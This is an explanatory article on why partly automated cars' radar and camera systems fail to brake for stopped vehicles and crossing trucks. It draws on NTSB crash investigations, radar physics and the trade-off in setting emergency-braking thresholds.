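# Why driver-assistance systems hit stationary vehicles, crossing trucks and motorcyclists

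## How a partly automated car detects and brakes for what is ahead

Many new cars can stay in their lane and keep a gap to the vehicle in front while the person at the wheel only watches. These cars have Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed together but which the human driver must supervise at all times. The name comes from the engineering body SAE International's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full). According to SAE's chart of the levels, reprinted in SAE Update (2022), a person using a Level 2 system is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. Ford sells one such system, BlueCruise. Tesla sells two, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), and both require supervision in privately owned cars.

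Level 2 systems, which combine lane centering with cruise control, are now common. Among model-year 2023 vehicles from nine large manufacturers, excluding Tesla, 54% had one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites that figure in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), its report on two Ford Mustang Mach-E crashes in early 2024. The crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killed three people in total.

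Four types of crash recur when cars are in partly automated mode. The car may hit a vehicle stopped in its lane, sometimes moments after the vehicle between them swerves away. It may drive into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing the road. It may hit something with an unusual shape or position, such as an overturned truck, a barrier or debris. Or it may hit a motorcyclist from behind at night. Each of these crashes happens only when the car brakes late or not at all and the driver also fails to step in.

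### Cruise control and emergency braking

Slowing for traffic and stopping for an obstacle are separate functions, even when they share the same sensors. A driver whose car slows smoothly for traffic may well assume that it will also stop for an obstacle.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a comfort function that holds a speed the driver has set and slows to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Under the international standard for ACC, ISO (2018), a system that works down to a standstill should try to stop behind a vehicle it is already tracking, within its limited braking ability, but it need not react to stationary or slow-moving objects. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, keeps that exemption. Tesla told Model S owners in a manual that cruise control was "not a collision warning or avoidance system". The NTSB quoted the manual in *Rear-End Collision Between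 a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), its brief on a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when it calculates that a collision is imminent, whether or not cruise control is on, and adds force if the driver is braking too weakly. Under the UN rule for heavy vehicles, published on the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, emergency braking starts when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², which cuts speed by about 9 mph every second. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver that a collision ahead is likely. It does not brake the car by itself, according to the 2024 braking rule from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.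 SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) does not count emergency interventions of this kind as driving automation, because they last only a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged.

The 2022 Mach-E, as the NTSB describes it, had all three functions, with different settings for each.

| | ACC | FCW | AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's control | Driver switches it on | Always on | On at every start; driver can switch it off |
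| Response | Slows the car | Chime and display | Brakes hard |
| Evidence needed | Sensors must confirm a hazard | Less than for AEB; radar alone can suffice for a moving object | High confidence from radar and camera together |
| Stopped vehicle at highway speed | No response above 65 mph | Possible, with enough confidence | Possible, but Ford would not expect it at night |

Both Fords were travelling above 70 mph when they reached the stopped cars. Above 65 mph, Ford's ACC does not respond to vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, a restriction similar to the Doppler filtering in early radar cruise control. Ford's reason was that signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can be mistaken for stationary vehicles, and braking suddenly for one of them endangers the traffic behind. So in both crashes only AEB could have braked, and it required the most evidence before acting.

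### What radar and cameras measure well and badly

Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. It measures how fast an object is approaching or receding from the shift in the echo's frequency. It works equally well in the dark, and bad weather affects it little. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates radar "high" for the accuracy of its distances but "low" for telling one kind of object from another. A typical radar returns a sparse scatter of points, and a bridge abutment can produce a strong, motionless echo much like that of a parked car.

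Cameras have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An image captures shape, colour and texture in detail, so software can use it to tell a truck from a road sign, though *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this ability degrades in poor visibility. A single image doesn't measure distance directly, so the software has to estimate it. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) illustrates the effect on accuracy with the public rankings for nuScenes, a collection of urban driving data that researchers use to test how well their software locates objects in three dimensions. The best camera-only method ranked 75th out of 338, while methods that used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance directly, held the first 67 places.

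Sensor fusion means combining radar and camera evidence into one judgement about an object. *RadarXFormer*, a 2026 paper on a new fusion design, distinguishes between merging raw data, merging the intermediate patterns that a neural network extracts, and merging finished lists of objects. Traditional systems widely use the last method, which depends heavily on the accuracy of each sensor's own detector.

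The system's design determines whether one sensor can make up for the other. *CLOCs-R* (2026) discusses CenterFusion, a research system that attaches radar echoes to objects the camera has found. Adding radar sharply reduced errors in estimated speed but barely improved detection, because the radar could only refine what the camera had already found. Such a design misses any object the camera misses, however strong its radar echo. Tesla described a similar dependence to the NTSB after the Culver City crash. AEB on that 2014 car required the radar and camera to agree, and a complex or unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent the vehicle's classification as a threat.

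### The steps from sensing to braking

The car first has to sense its surroundings. The Mach-E carried a mid-range radar behind the middle of the front bumper, short-range radars at the four corners, and a forward camera at the top of the windshield.

An object detector is a neural network that finds and labels objects in the data from such sensors. Engineers train it on large numbers of labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a car looks like. The mix of objects, scenes and conditions in these examples is called the training distribution, and the network is most reliable on things that resemble it. The network also has a limited list of labels. The nuScenes detection test covers 10 categories of object, and COCO, a widely used collection of everyday images, covers 80.

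Tracking links detections from one instant to the next, giving the software a history of each object's position and speed, including whether it has ever moved. Repeated detections raise confidence that an object is real, because a stray echo or a patch of glare tends to vanish. Drivers are baffled when ACC stops behind a car that brakes to a halt in a queue but ignores one that halted a minute earlier. This may happen because the tracking history shows the first car moving, whereas the sensors detected the second only after it had stopped.

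The software then has to work out whether the object lies in the car's path. On a bend, a car on the shoulder can be straight ahead while a car in the same lane is well off to one side. Errors in an object's bearing matter more at a distance. At 90 m, an error of one degree shifts the object's apparent position by about 1.6 m, nearly half the width of a highway lane. A fast car has to select its target at long range to brake in time, and Ford told NTSB investigators that the probability of selecting the wrong target rises at long range.

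Threat assessment asks how soon a collision would happen. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. UN Regulation 152, the emergency-braking rule for passenger cars that MarkLines reproduces, defines it in the same way. Take a car at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) with a stopped vehicle 90 m ahead:

TTC = 90 m ÷ 30 m/s = 3 s

If the vehicle ahead were moving at 25 m/s, the gap would close at only 5 m/s, and the TTC from the same distance would be 18 seconds. A stopped vehicle therefore leaves much less time for the earlier steps. For every half-second the software spends confirming the object, the car travels 15 m in which it could have been braking.

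Finally, when the time to collision is short enough and confidence in the object is high enough, the software triggers a warning and then the brakes. The brakes take time to build up force (0.2 seconds in the NTSB's calculations).

The system can give a false alarm, which is a warning or braking when there is no real hazard, or make a missed detection, which is a late response, or none, to a real hazard. Engineers choose the thresholds knowing that reducing one error tends to increase the other.

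### Two seconds of data from Philadelphia

The Mach-E in Philadelphia stored data from the last two seconds before impact, which show part of this process in a real crash. At 3:16 a.m. the car was traveling at about 71 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Hyundai Elantra was stopped in the lane ahead, behind a Toyota Prius that had broken down.

Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 209 feet away, but the Ford recorded a different, moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The Ford still computed a time to collision for it, as if the two were on a collision course, possibly because the road curved.

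The module first recorded the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet ahead. The camera had registered no threat, so the NTSB thinks the radar alone most likely produced this detection. Confidence in the detection stayed too low to trigger AEB. The software requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react. The NTSB believes the system did not detect the Elantra until those final moments. That is probably right, but the module saves data only on the vehicle the system treats as the lead, so it would not have recorded an earlier echo that the software had discarded.

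Investigators found no mechanical defect in the car. Ford told them that it would not expect current radar-and-camera AEB to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the system could do. AEB can therefore miss a vehicle even when nothing is broken. This was also true in early crossing-path collisions, in which the other vehicle travels across the car's path. After a Tesla hit a crossing truck in Florida in 2016, the NTSB found that no manufacturer had designed its 2016 models to brake in that situation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018).

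### The driver as the remaining safeguard

A Level 2 system can have such gaps and still meet its definition, because the driver is supposed to cover them. In San Antonio, the Ford's driver had time to do so, since the stopped Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. He was looking for a charging station on the navigation screen and spent about one of the last five seconds looking at the road. His final glance up lasted 0.2 seconds. The Philadelphia driver faced forward for all of the last five seconds, but she was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08.

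Even drivers who are sober and off their phones can miss hazards, because people are bad at watching for things that almost never happen. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which participants briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. Brief views in a laboratory differ greatly from an hour on the interstate, but a driver whose car has handled every traffic queue so far has a similar reason not to expect a hazard.

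There is also no good evidence that adding automatic steering makes up for the loss of driver attention it causes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only features such as FCW and AEB. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. Those cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better or worse. The NTSB named the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation as the probable cause of the San Antonio crash, and listed the inability of the car's systems, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

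## Why early radar cruise control ignored stationary objects

Radar-based adaptive cruise control (ACC) reached the market in 1998, in the Mercedes-Benz S-Class. For most of the next two decades, these systems followed moving traffic well but commonly did not respond to a car that was already stationary. Engineers designed them this way because the radar received similar echoes from stationary cars, signs, bridges, guard rails and manhole covers, and measured too little about each object for the software to pick out the cars.

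### How radar measures distance, speed and direction

A car radar transmits chirps, which are short bursts of radio waves whose frequency climbs steadily. By the time an echo arrives, the transmitter has reached a higher frequency, and the difference grows with distance. Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RaMOD*, give the relation as

frequency difference = 2SR ÷ c

where R is the distance, S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency climbs and c is the speed of light. Bialer and Kolpinizki, in *Multi-Doppler Resolution Automotive Radar*, a 2017 paper from General Motors, simulated a 77 GHz radar whose chirps climb by 1 GHz in 32 millionths of a second. An echo from 150 m away takes one millionth of a second to return, so it arrives about 31 MHz behind the transmitter. With a sweep that wide, two objects produce separate echoes if their distances differ by as little as 15 cm.

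Closing speed comes from the Doppler effect, which raises the frequency of an echo from anything the car is approaching:

Doppler shift = 2v ÷ wavelength

Here v is the closing speed, and the 2 appears because the car's motion shortens both the outward and the return trip. At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 3.9 mm. For a car driving at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, the shift is

2 × 30 m/s ÷ 0.0039 m ≈ 15,400 Hz, or 15.4 kHz

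If the vehicle ahead is moving at 25 m/s, the shift is only about 2.6 kHz.

The software finds the shift by comparing successive chirps. Between two chirps in the General Motors simulation, a car at 30 m/s moves about 1 mm closer to the stopped vehicle, which shortens the round trip by 2 mm. That is half a wavelength, so the second echo returns half a cycle out of step with the first. Conventional radars collect chirps for 25 to 50 milliseconds, according to Bialer and Kolpinizki, which is long enough to separate shifts that differ by 20 to 40 Hz. This corresponds to a speed difference of 4 to 8 cm/s, small enough to distinguish a car moving at 1 mph from a parked one.

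Direction is harder to measure. The radar has a row of receiving antennas, and an echo from one side reaches the nearer antennas slightly earlier. The delay gives the angle, and a wider row can distinguish smaller angles. With eight antennas half a wavelength apart, the simulated radar had a beam about 14 degrees wide. Two objects closer together than that, at the same distance and speed, tend to merge into one. At 150 m, the beam is 37 m wide. Narrowing it to 4 degrees would take a row of antennas three and a half times as wide.

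### Why a stopped car resembles a bridge

Stationary objects straight ahead approach a moving car at the car's own speed. At 30 m/s, a stopped car, a road sign, a bridge and a manhole cover all produce the same Doppler shift of 15.4 kHz. The radar can use this shift to separate them from a vehicle moving at 25 m/s, but not to tell which of them is a vehicle.

The shift also depends on the object's direction. The full formula multiplies the shift by the cosine of the angle between the car's direction of travel and the direction to the object, because the distance to something overhead or off to one side shrinks slightly more slowly. The table below shows that this helps little at long range. It assumes a car at 30 m/s, a 4-degree beam and a sign 5 m higher than the radar.

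| Distance ahead | Time to collision | Width of the beam | Angle up to the sign | Doppler difference between the sign and a stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 5.0 s | 10.5 m | 1.9° | 9 Hz |
| 100 m | 3.3 s | 7.0 m | 2.9° | 19 Hz |
| 50 m | 1.7 s | 3.5 m | 5.7° | 76 Hz |
| 25 m | 0.8 s | 1.7 m | 11.3° | 299 Hz |

A radar that resolves differences of 20 to 40 Hz cannot detect a 9 Hz difference at 150 m. The difference becomes measurable as the car gets closer, but a post 5 m to the side of the car's path still produces the same reading as a sign 5 m overhead.

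The beam is about 10 m wide at 150 m, which is nearly three highway lanes. Software can estimate the direction of a single isolated object more finely than that, but few objects on a highway are isolated. If a car in the lane, a van on the shoulder and a stretch of guard rail all lie within the beam at about the same distance, their echoes overlap. This shifts their apparent positions, and a strong echo can hide a weak one. Guard rails and other roadside structures cause so many detections that software may mistake them for stationary road users, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021).

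Early units measured height poorly or not at all. Comparing signals from antennas in a horizontal row gives no information about height, and the vertical field of view was narrow. The same 2021 paper gives poor height measurement as the reason radar has trouble with bridges and sign gantries, where the software must decide whether the car can pass underneath.

Even an accurate vertical angle would not show whether the car will pass under an object, because roads are not flat. If the road drops by 5 m over the next 150 m, a gradient of just over 3%, the sign in the table is level with the radar. Tesla described this problem in a September 2016 blog post, which Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology* reproduces in full. Tesla wrote that a sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips, often appears to be in the car's path, and that by the time the car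 is close enough for the slope to change, it is too late to brake.

The strength of an echo is a poor guide to an object's size. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, and a dish-shaped metal surface can make an object seem many times larger than it is. Tesla gave the example of a discarded soda can with its concave bottom facing the car. Wood and painted plastic are almost transparent to radar, and people are partly transparent.

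A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 150 m to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s², so cruise control has to decide whether to brake while the object is still far away, when all this evidence is weakest.

### Following only what has moved

Engineers instead relied on closing speed, the one thing that radar measured very well. Subtracting an object's closing speed from the car's own speed gives the object's speed over the ground. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s, an object it is closing on at 5 m/s must be moving at 25 m/s, and one it is closing on at 30 m/s is stationary. Early ACC followed only objects that it had detected moving over the ground, which excluded bridges but included almost all vehicles in flowing traffic.

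The rule fails when a vehicle has stopped before the radar first detects it. The fire truck at Culver City came into view when the vehicle ahead of the Tesla changed lanes, so the radar had never detected it moving. The rule can also exclude a trailer that is moving across the road, because almost none of its motion is towards or away from the radar.

*RANSAC* (2021), from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, describes one way to separate moving objects from stationary ones, used in a reference design for radars at the corners of a car. The software examines how closing speed varies with angle. For stationary objects, the speeds fall on a single curve, highest straight ahead and lower towards the sides. The software fits a curve to a few randomly chosen points, counts how many other points lie close to it, and repeats the process with a new selection. The curve with the most points close to it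 describes the stationary surroundings. Points off that curve belong to moving objects, and the software sends only those to the tracker. Points from a parked car lie on the curve, so the tracker never receives them.

### Warnings in owners' manuals

Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, a page from the 2022 Ram manual, states that "ACC does not react to stationary objects or vehicles." If the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped one, ACC will not respond, because "it did not previously detect movement from" the stopped vehicle.

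When a Volvo V90 is following a moving vehicle and its target changes to a stationary one, the response of its adaptive cruise control (ACC) depends on speed, according to the manual's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*. Below 30 km/h (20 mph), ACC brakes. Above about 30 km/h, it "will ignore the stationary vehicle and instead accelerate to the stored speed". It accelerates because it has no target left once the moving vehicle has gone, so it returns to the speed the driver chose.

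Volvo does not give a reason for the limit, but distance probably explains it. Braking from 30 km/h at 3 m/s² takes only about 12 m, and at 12 m a 4-degree beam is less than 1 m wide. Even below 5 km/h, the system goes into standby if it cannot determine whether the target is a stationary vehicle or something else, such as a speed bump.

Adding automatic steering does not change this. Polestar, Volvo's sister brand, gives the same warning in *Change of target with cruise control functions* for both ordinary ACC and Pilot Assist, which also steers.

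Ford was less explicit. The manual for the 2022 Mach-E warned that ACC was not a crash-avoidance system, but the NTSB noted that it did not specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles. (*Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), NHTSA's summary of its own investigation, gives the threshold as 62 mph.) NHTSA collected 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash in BlueCruise cars and other Fords with a hands-on steering system, and found among them a pattern of complaints that ACC had not responded to a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. Drivers often described the lack of braking as unexpected, which is understandable if the manual had not mentioned the threshold.

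### Radar detects stationary objects

Radar can detect stationary objects, contrary to a common explanation of these crashes, but software then discards the echo or gives it little weight. Volvo's ACC brakes for stationary vehicles at low speed. The Ford's late detection of the stopped Elantra in Philadelphia most likely came from radar. In 2016, Tesla proposed having its cars map signs and bridges by radar, which would be impossible if stationary objects returned no signal.

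Adaptive cruise control (ACC) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) can treat a stationary vehicle differently, even in the same car. AEB may still brake for a stopped vehicle that ACC has ignored. Some of the Ford drivers in NHTSA's files reported that AEB, or their own hard braking, had prevented a collision after ACC failed to slow. However, the NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or rule out emergency braking for a stationary vehicle if only radar has detected it.

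Waiting makes a stopped car much easier to tell from a sign, but it leaves far less room to brake. Suppose AEB decides whether to brake 1.5 seconds before a collision, with the car still doing 30 m/s. The object is then 45 m away. At that distance, the 4-degree beam is about 3 m wide, which is narrower than a lane, and the sign from the table is more than 6 degrees above the radar.

### Early ways to tell bridges from cars

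Radar can estimate height without any vertical row of antennas. Some of the radio waves travel directly between the radar and the object, while others bounce off the road on the way. The second route is slightly longer, by approximately

2 × radar height × object height ÷ distance

As the car approaches, this extra length changes, so the echo strengthens and fades as the two sets of waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other. This happens faster for higher objects. With a radar mounted 0.5 m above the road, the echo from a bridge 5 m up goes through about four cycles as the car moves from 150 m to 100 m away, while the echo from a reflector 0.5 m up, such as the back of a car, goes through less than half a cycle.

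*FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) tested multipath reflections using a metal reflector at heights from 0 to 2.5 m and found them suitable for estimating height in road use. Earlier researchers had used them to tell bridges from stationary vehicles. Bridges were already a recognised problem at distances of 50 to 200 m, according to the summary of the field in *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019).

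However, the method takes time. Covering the 50 m in the example takes 1.7 seconds at 30 m/s, and the radar has to track the same echo throughout. Real vehicles also reflect from several points at different heights, which makes the pattern less clean than that from a single metal reflector.

Tesla's cars had carried radar since October 2014, but only to supplement the camera. In 2016, Tesla planned to let radar trigger braking even if the camera had detected nothing, starting with version 8 of its software. The plan relied on experience of particular places. The new software would also extract six times as many objects from the same hardware and compare snapshots taken every tenth of a second to weed out stray reflections.

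To deal with bridges and signs, the cars would at first take no action except to record each stationary object's position and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a whitelist tied to that location. Braking would start mildly and reach full force only when the system put the probability of a collision at about 99.99%.

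A whitelist of this kind should reduce false alarms at familiar bridges, but it would not prevent them at new signs that have yet to be listed. Tesla did not explain how the software would treat a car that had broken down beneath a listed sign.

### Radar that measures height

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures an object's vertical angle as well as its distance, horizontal angle and closing speed. It uses several transmitters and receivers. Each pair of a transmitter and a receiver acts like one antenna in a larger array, so 12 transmitters and 16 receivers can act like up to 192 antennas. Designers can spread these antennas vertically as well as horizontally. If the height measurements are good enough, software can tell that a sign is above the car's roof, a manhole cover is on the road surface and a stopped vehicle is in between.

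Radar can measure height very precisely in favourable conditions. For *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025), researchers slid a radar along a 1 m rail in a test chamber and combined the echoes from along the way to imitate a much larger antenna. They measured a reflector's height as 33.9 cm when it was at 33 cm, and as 62.8 cm when it was at 63 cm. A second reflector, centred 5 cm above the floor, was measured at 6.4 cm.

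Those results don't apply directly to a stopped car on a highway. The radar faced at right angles to its motion, where moving along the rail changes the viewing angle most. Driving straight at an object barely changes the angle. The scene was also the size of a room, and an angular error that misplaces an object by 1 cm across a room misplaces it by proportionally more at longer distances.

*4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of current imaging radar. Echoes are still sparse and uneven, the size and calibration of the antenna array limit the accuracy of height measurements, and reflections that take indirect routes can create false objects or hide real ones. Imaging radar gives software a way to tell a bridge from a car, which early units lacked, but the software still has to assess how reliable the radar data is.

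### Neural networks on radar data

Conventional processing discards most of what the radar receives before the system tries to identify objects. The radar's measurements form a grid of distances, angles and speeds. A threshold test called CFAR (constant false alarm rate) compares the signal in each cell with the signals around it and keeps only the cells that stand out, leaving a scatter of points. Wu and colleagues point out that this test discards weak echoes, so later software cannot recover them.

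One remedy is to replace the CFAR threshold with a neural network. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) compared the two on the same street scenes. In one scene, CFAR produced a ring of false points because the strong echo from a van spilled into neighbouring angles. The network produced a denser set of points and kept most objects in the right place and shape.

Engineers often use lidar to train such networks. CORENet, one of the systems that Wu and colleagues review, uses lidar during training to learn which radar echoes come from real surfaces, and then runs on radar alone. Another, R2LDM, generates extra points to fill out the shape of an object and outputs six to ten times as many points as the radar supplied. CORENet's approach has an advantage for emergency braking because every point it keeps is an echo that the radar measured, with a real signal strength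 and closing speed. A generated point is a prediction, and a wrong one could place an obstacle on an empty road.

Other networks work on the full grid instead of the points. *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly do this because it preserves more information. The richer data should help especially with stationary vehicles, since a network can learn from the extent and pattern of an echo when its Doppler shift provides no useful information. But radars differ in antenna layout, signal and processing, and Wu and colleagues warn that a network trained on one sensor may learn that sensor's peculiarities. A carmaker that changes its radar supplier may have to collect new data and retrain the network.

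Learned detectors can also depend heavily on motion. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which removing Doppler measurements cut a radar detector's average precision from 38.0 to 29.1. This score reflects both missed objects and false detections. Doppler is least useful for telling a stopped car from a stationary background, so a detector's overall score may overstate how well it finds stopped cars.

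Fang and colleagues' system, RaMOD, works on the full grid and still filters out stationary objects. For each frame, it estimates the car's own motion, predicts the Doppler shift that stationary objects should have at each angle, and suppresses the echoes that match. A network then detects road users in what remains. On the team's own recordings from city streets and highways, its average precision was 80.8%, 15.7 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method that used the same kind of grid.

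The filtering suits RaMOD's purpose of finding moving road users. Parked cars and buildings would otherwise clutter the data, and their Doppler shifts can overlap with those of moving vehicles. But a car stopped in the lane has the same Doppler signature as the buildings, so the filter suppresses it too. An emergency-braking system that used RaMOD would need a separate detector for stationary vehicles that works from the unfiltered data.

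## Setting the braking threshold between false alarms and missed hazards

Radar and camera data rarely prove that a collision is coming, so AEB software has to act on a probability. In simplified form, it calculates a score that rises with the evidence for a collision and brakes when the score passes a threshold. Real systems apply several conditions at once, such as distance, object type and the driver's actions, but together these work much like a single threshold.

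A lower threshold makes the car brake for more real hazards, but also for more shadows and bridges. Designers have had to choose a threshold since the first AEB systems went on sale in the 2000s.

### Why one error in a million is too many

Take a driver who spends 400 hours a year on the road, in a car whose software decides ten times a second whether to brake:

400 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 decisions = 14.4 million decisions a year

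If the software wrongly triggers hard braking in one of every million decisions, the car brakes unnecessarily about 14 times a year. If the driver needs automatic emergency braking (AEB) once in ten years, the car will brake unnecessarily about 144 times over that period and at most once for a real emergency. Fewer than 1% of its hard brakes will be justified, even if it never misses a hazard.

The calculation treats each decision as independent, which exaggerates the problem somewhat. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so wrong decisions come in bursts, and several may cause only one false brake. But even one false brake per car every ten years would mean 300,000 a year across 3 million cars.

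A simple model illustrates the trade-off in reducing that number. Suppose the scores for harmless scenes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for real hazards follow a curve of the same width with an average of 6. The last column shows the results if better sensors or software raise the average hazard score to 7.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate per decision | False brakes a year | Hazards missed | Hazards missed with better sensing |
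|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 144 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 4.8 | 1 in 1 million | 14 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 | 21% | 3.6% |
| 5.6 | 1 in 100 million | 0.14 | 35% | 8.3% |

Cutting false brakes from 14 a year to one every seven years raises the share of hazards missed from 11% to 35%. Real scores don't follow bell curves this neatly, especially at the extremes, where AEB operates, but the direction of the trade-off is the same.

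### Weighing a false brake against a collision

In principle, the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Braking is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability of a collision, B is the harm that braking would prevent and C is the harm done by braking for nothing. If preventing a collision is worth 50 false brakes, the car should brake whenever p is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A false chime does far less harm than a false hard brake, which is why forward collision warning can use a lower threshold than AEB.

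Carmakers have aimed for much more certainty than 2%. In 2016, Tesla planned to require 99.99% certainty for full-force radar braking. Taken literally, that threshold implies that one unnecessary full-force stop is as bad as 10,000 preventable collisions. It is hard to see how injuries alone could justify such a ratio.

Other considerations favor a higher threshold. A driver whose car keeps braking for nothing may switch AEB off and lose all of its protection. Drivers also handle most real hazards unaided, which reduces the benefit of braking early. And because the driver is responsible for watching the road, a carmaker may expect more blame for a car that brakes on an empty highway than for one that fails to brake for a hazard.

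### Ways to avoid false alarms, and what they cost

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence before braking. If random noise causes a false detection once in a thousand decisions, it will cause two in a row only once in a million. At ten decisions a second, waiting for a second decision adds a tenth of a second, or 3 m of travel at 30 m/s (67 mph). This works well against noise that changes from one moment to the next. It adds the same delay but helps less against a shadow across the road, which looks much the same in the next image.

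Uber built a much longer wait into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental system designed to do all the driving on mapped routes, rather than a Level 2 product, and a human operator was on board to intervene. According to the NTSB, Uber was concerned about false alarms, so its software held back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Radar first detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the history of her movement. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph. After the one-second wait, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision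 entirely. It would not have, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit her at 39 mph. If the car had been braking at 7 m/s², the system's limit, within 0.2 seconds of recognising the emergency, the impact speed would have been roughly 25 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own AEB during testing. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her cell phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that can only make a collision less severe.

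Another way to reduce false alarms is to require radar and camera to agree before braking, as AEB did in the Tesla that hit the fire truck at Culver City. If each sensor raises a false alarm once in a thousand decisions, and for unrelated reasons, both will do so together once in a million. But the system will then miss a hazard whenever either sensor does. If each sensor misses 5% of hazards, again for unrelated reasons, the system will miss almost 10%.

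AEB can also reduce false alarms by waiting until about the last second before impact to brake. By then the driver has had most of the available time to brake or steer, and a car ahead that was about to turn off the road has usually done so. The delay matters little at city speeds. A car that starts braking at 9 m/s² one second before it would hit a stopped vehicle can stop in time from 30 mph, even if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up force, but from 67 mph it will still hit the vehicle at about 48 mph.

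Braking a little too early can annoy drivers even when the vehicle ahead is real. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles whose emergency braking could start sooner than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) gives the cause as camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect imminent frontal crashes. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. The remedy was new software, tuned to match drivers' expectations about when the car should brake and how close it should get. The change in effect moved the braking threshold, and presumably leaves the car slightly less time to brake in a real emergency.

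Finally, designers can limit the speeds at which AEB works or how much it slows the car. The 2017 Volvo XC90, the model Uber was using, could avoid hitting another vehicle if the difference in speed was no more than 31 mph. Above that, it could only reduce the severity of the crash. Its system for pedestrians and cyclists worked up to 43 mph and could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. Limits like these make false braking less dangerous, since the car behind has less speed to lose, but they also reduce protection in the fastest and deadliest crashes.

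Early industry commitments required very little braking. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised US regulators and insurers that they would fit AEB to nearly all their cars. To qualify, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A system that braked late and only at low speed could meet that standard, although many current systems do much better.

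### Crashes prevented in real traffic

Even with these compromises, AEB prevents many crashes. The largest US estimates come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police crash reports from 16 states.

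The researchers compared crashes that AEB should affect with control crashes that it should not, because they did not know how far each car had been driven and so could not calculate crashes per mile. If cars without AEB run into the vehicle ahead twice for every control crash, and cars with AEB do so once, AEB has roughly halved such collisions, whatever the mileage. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

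| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

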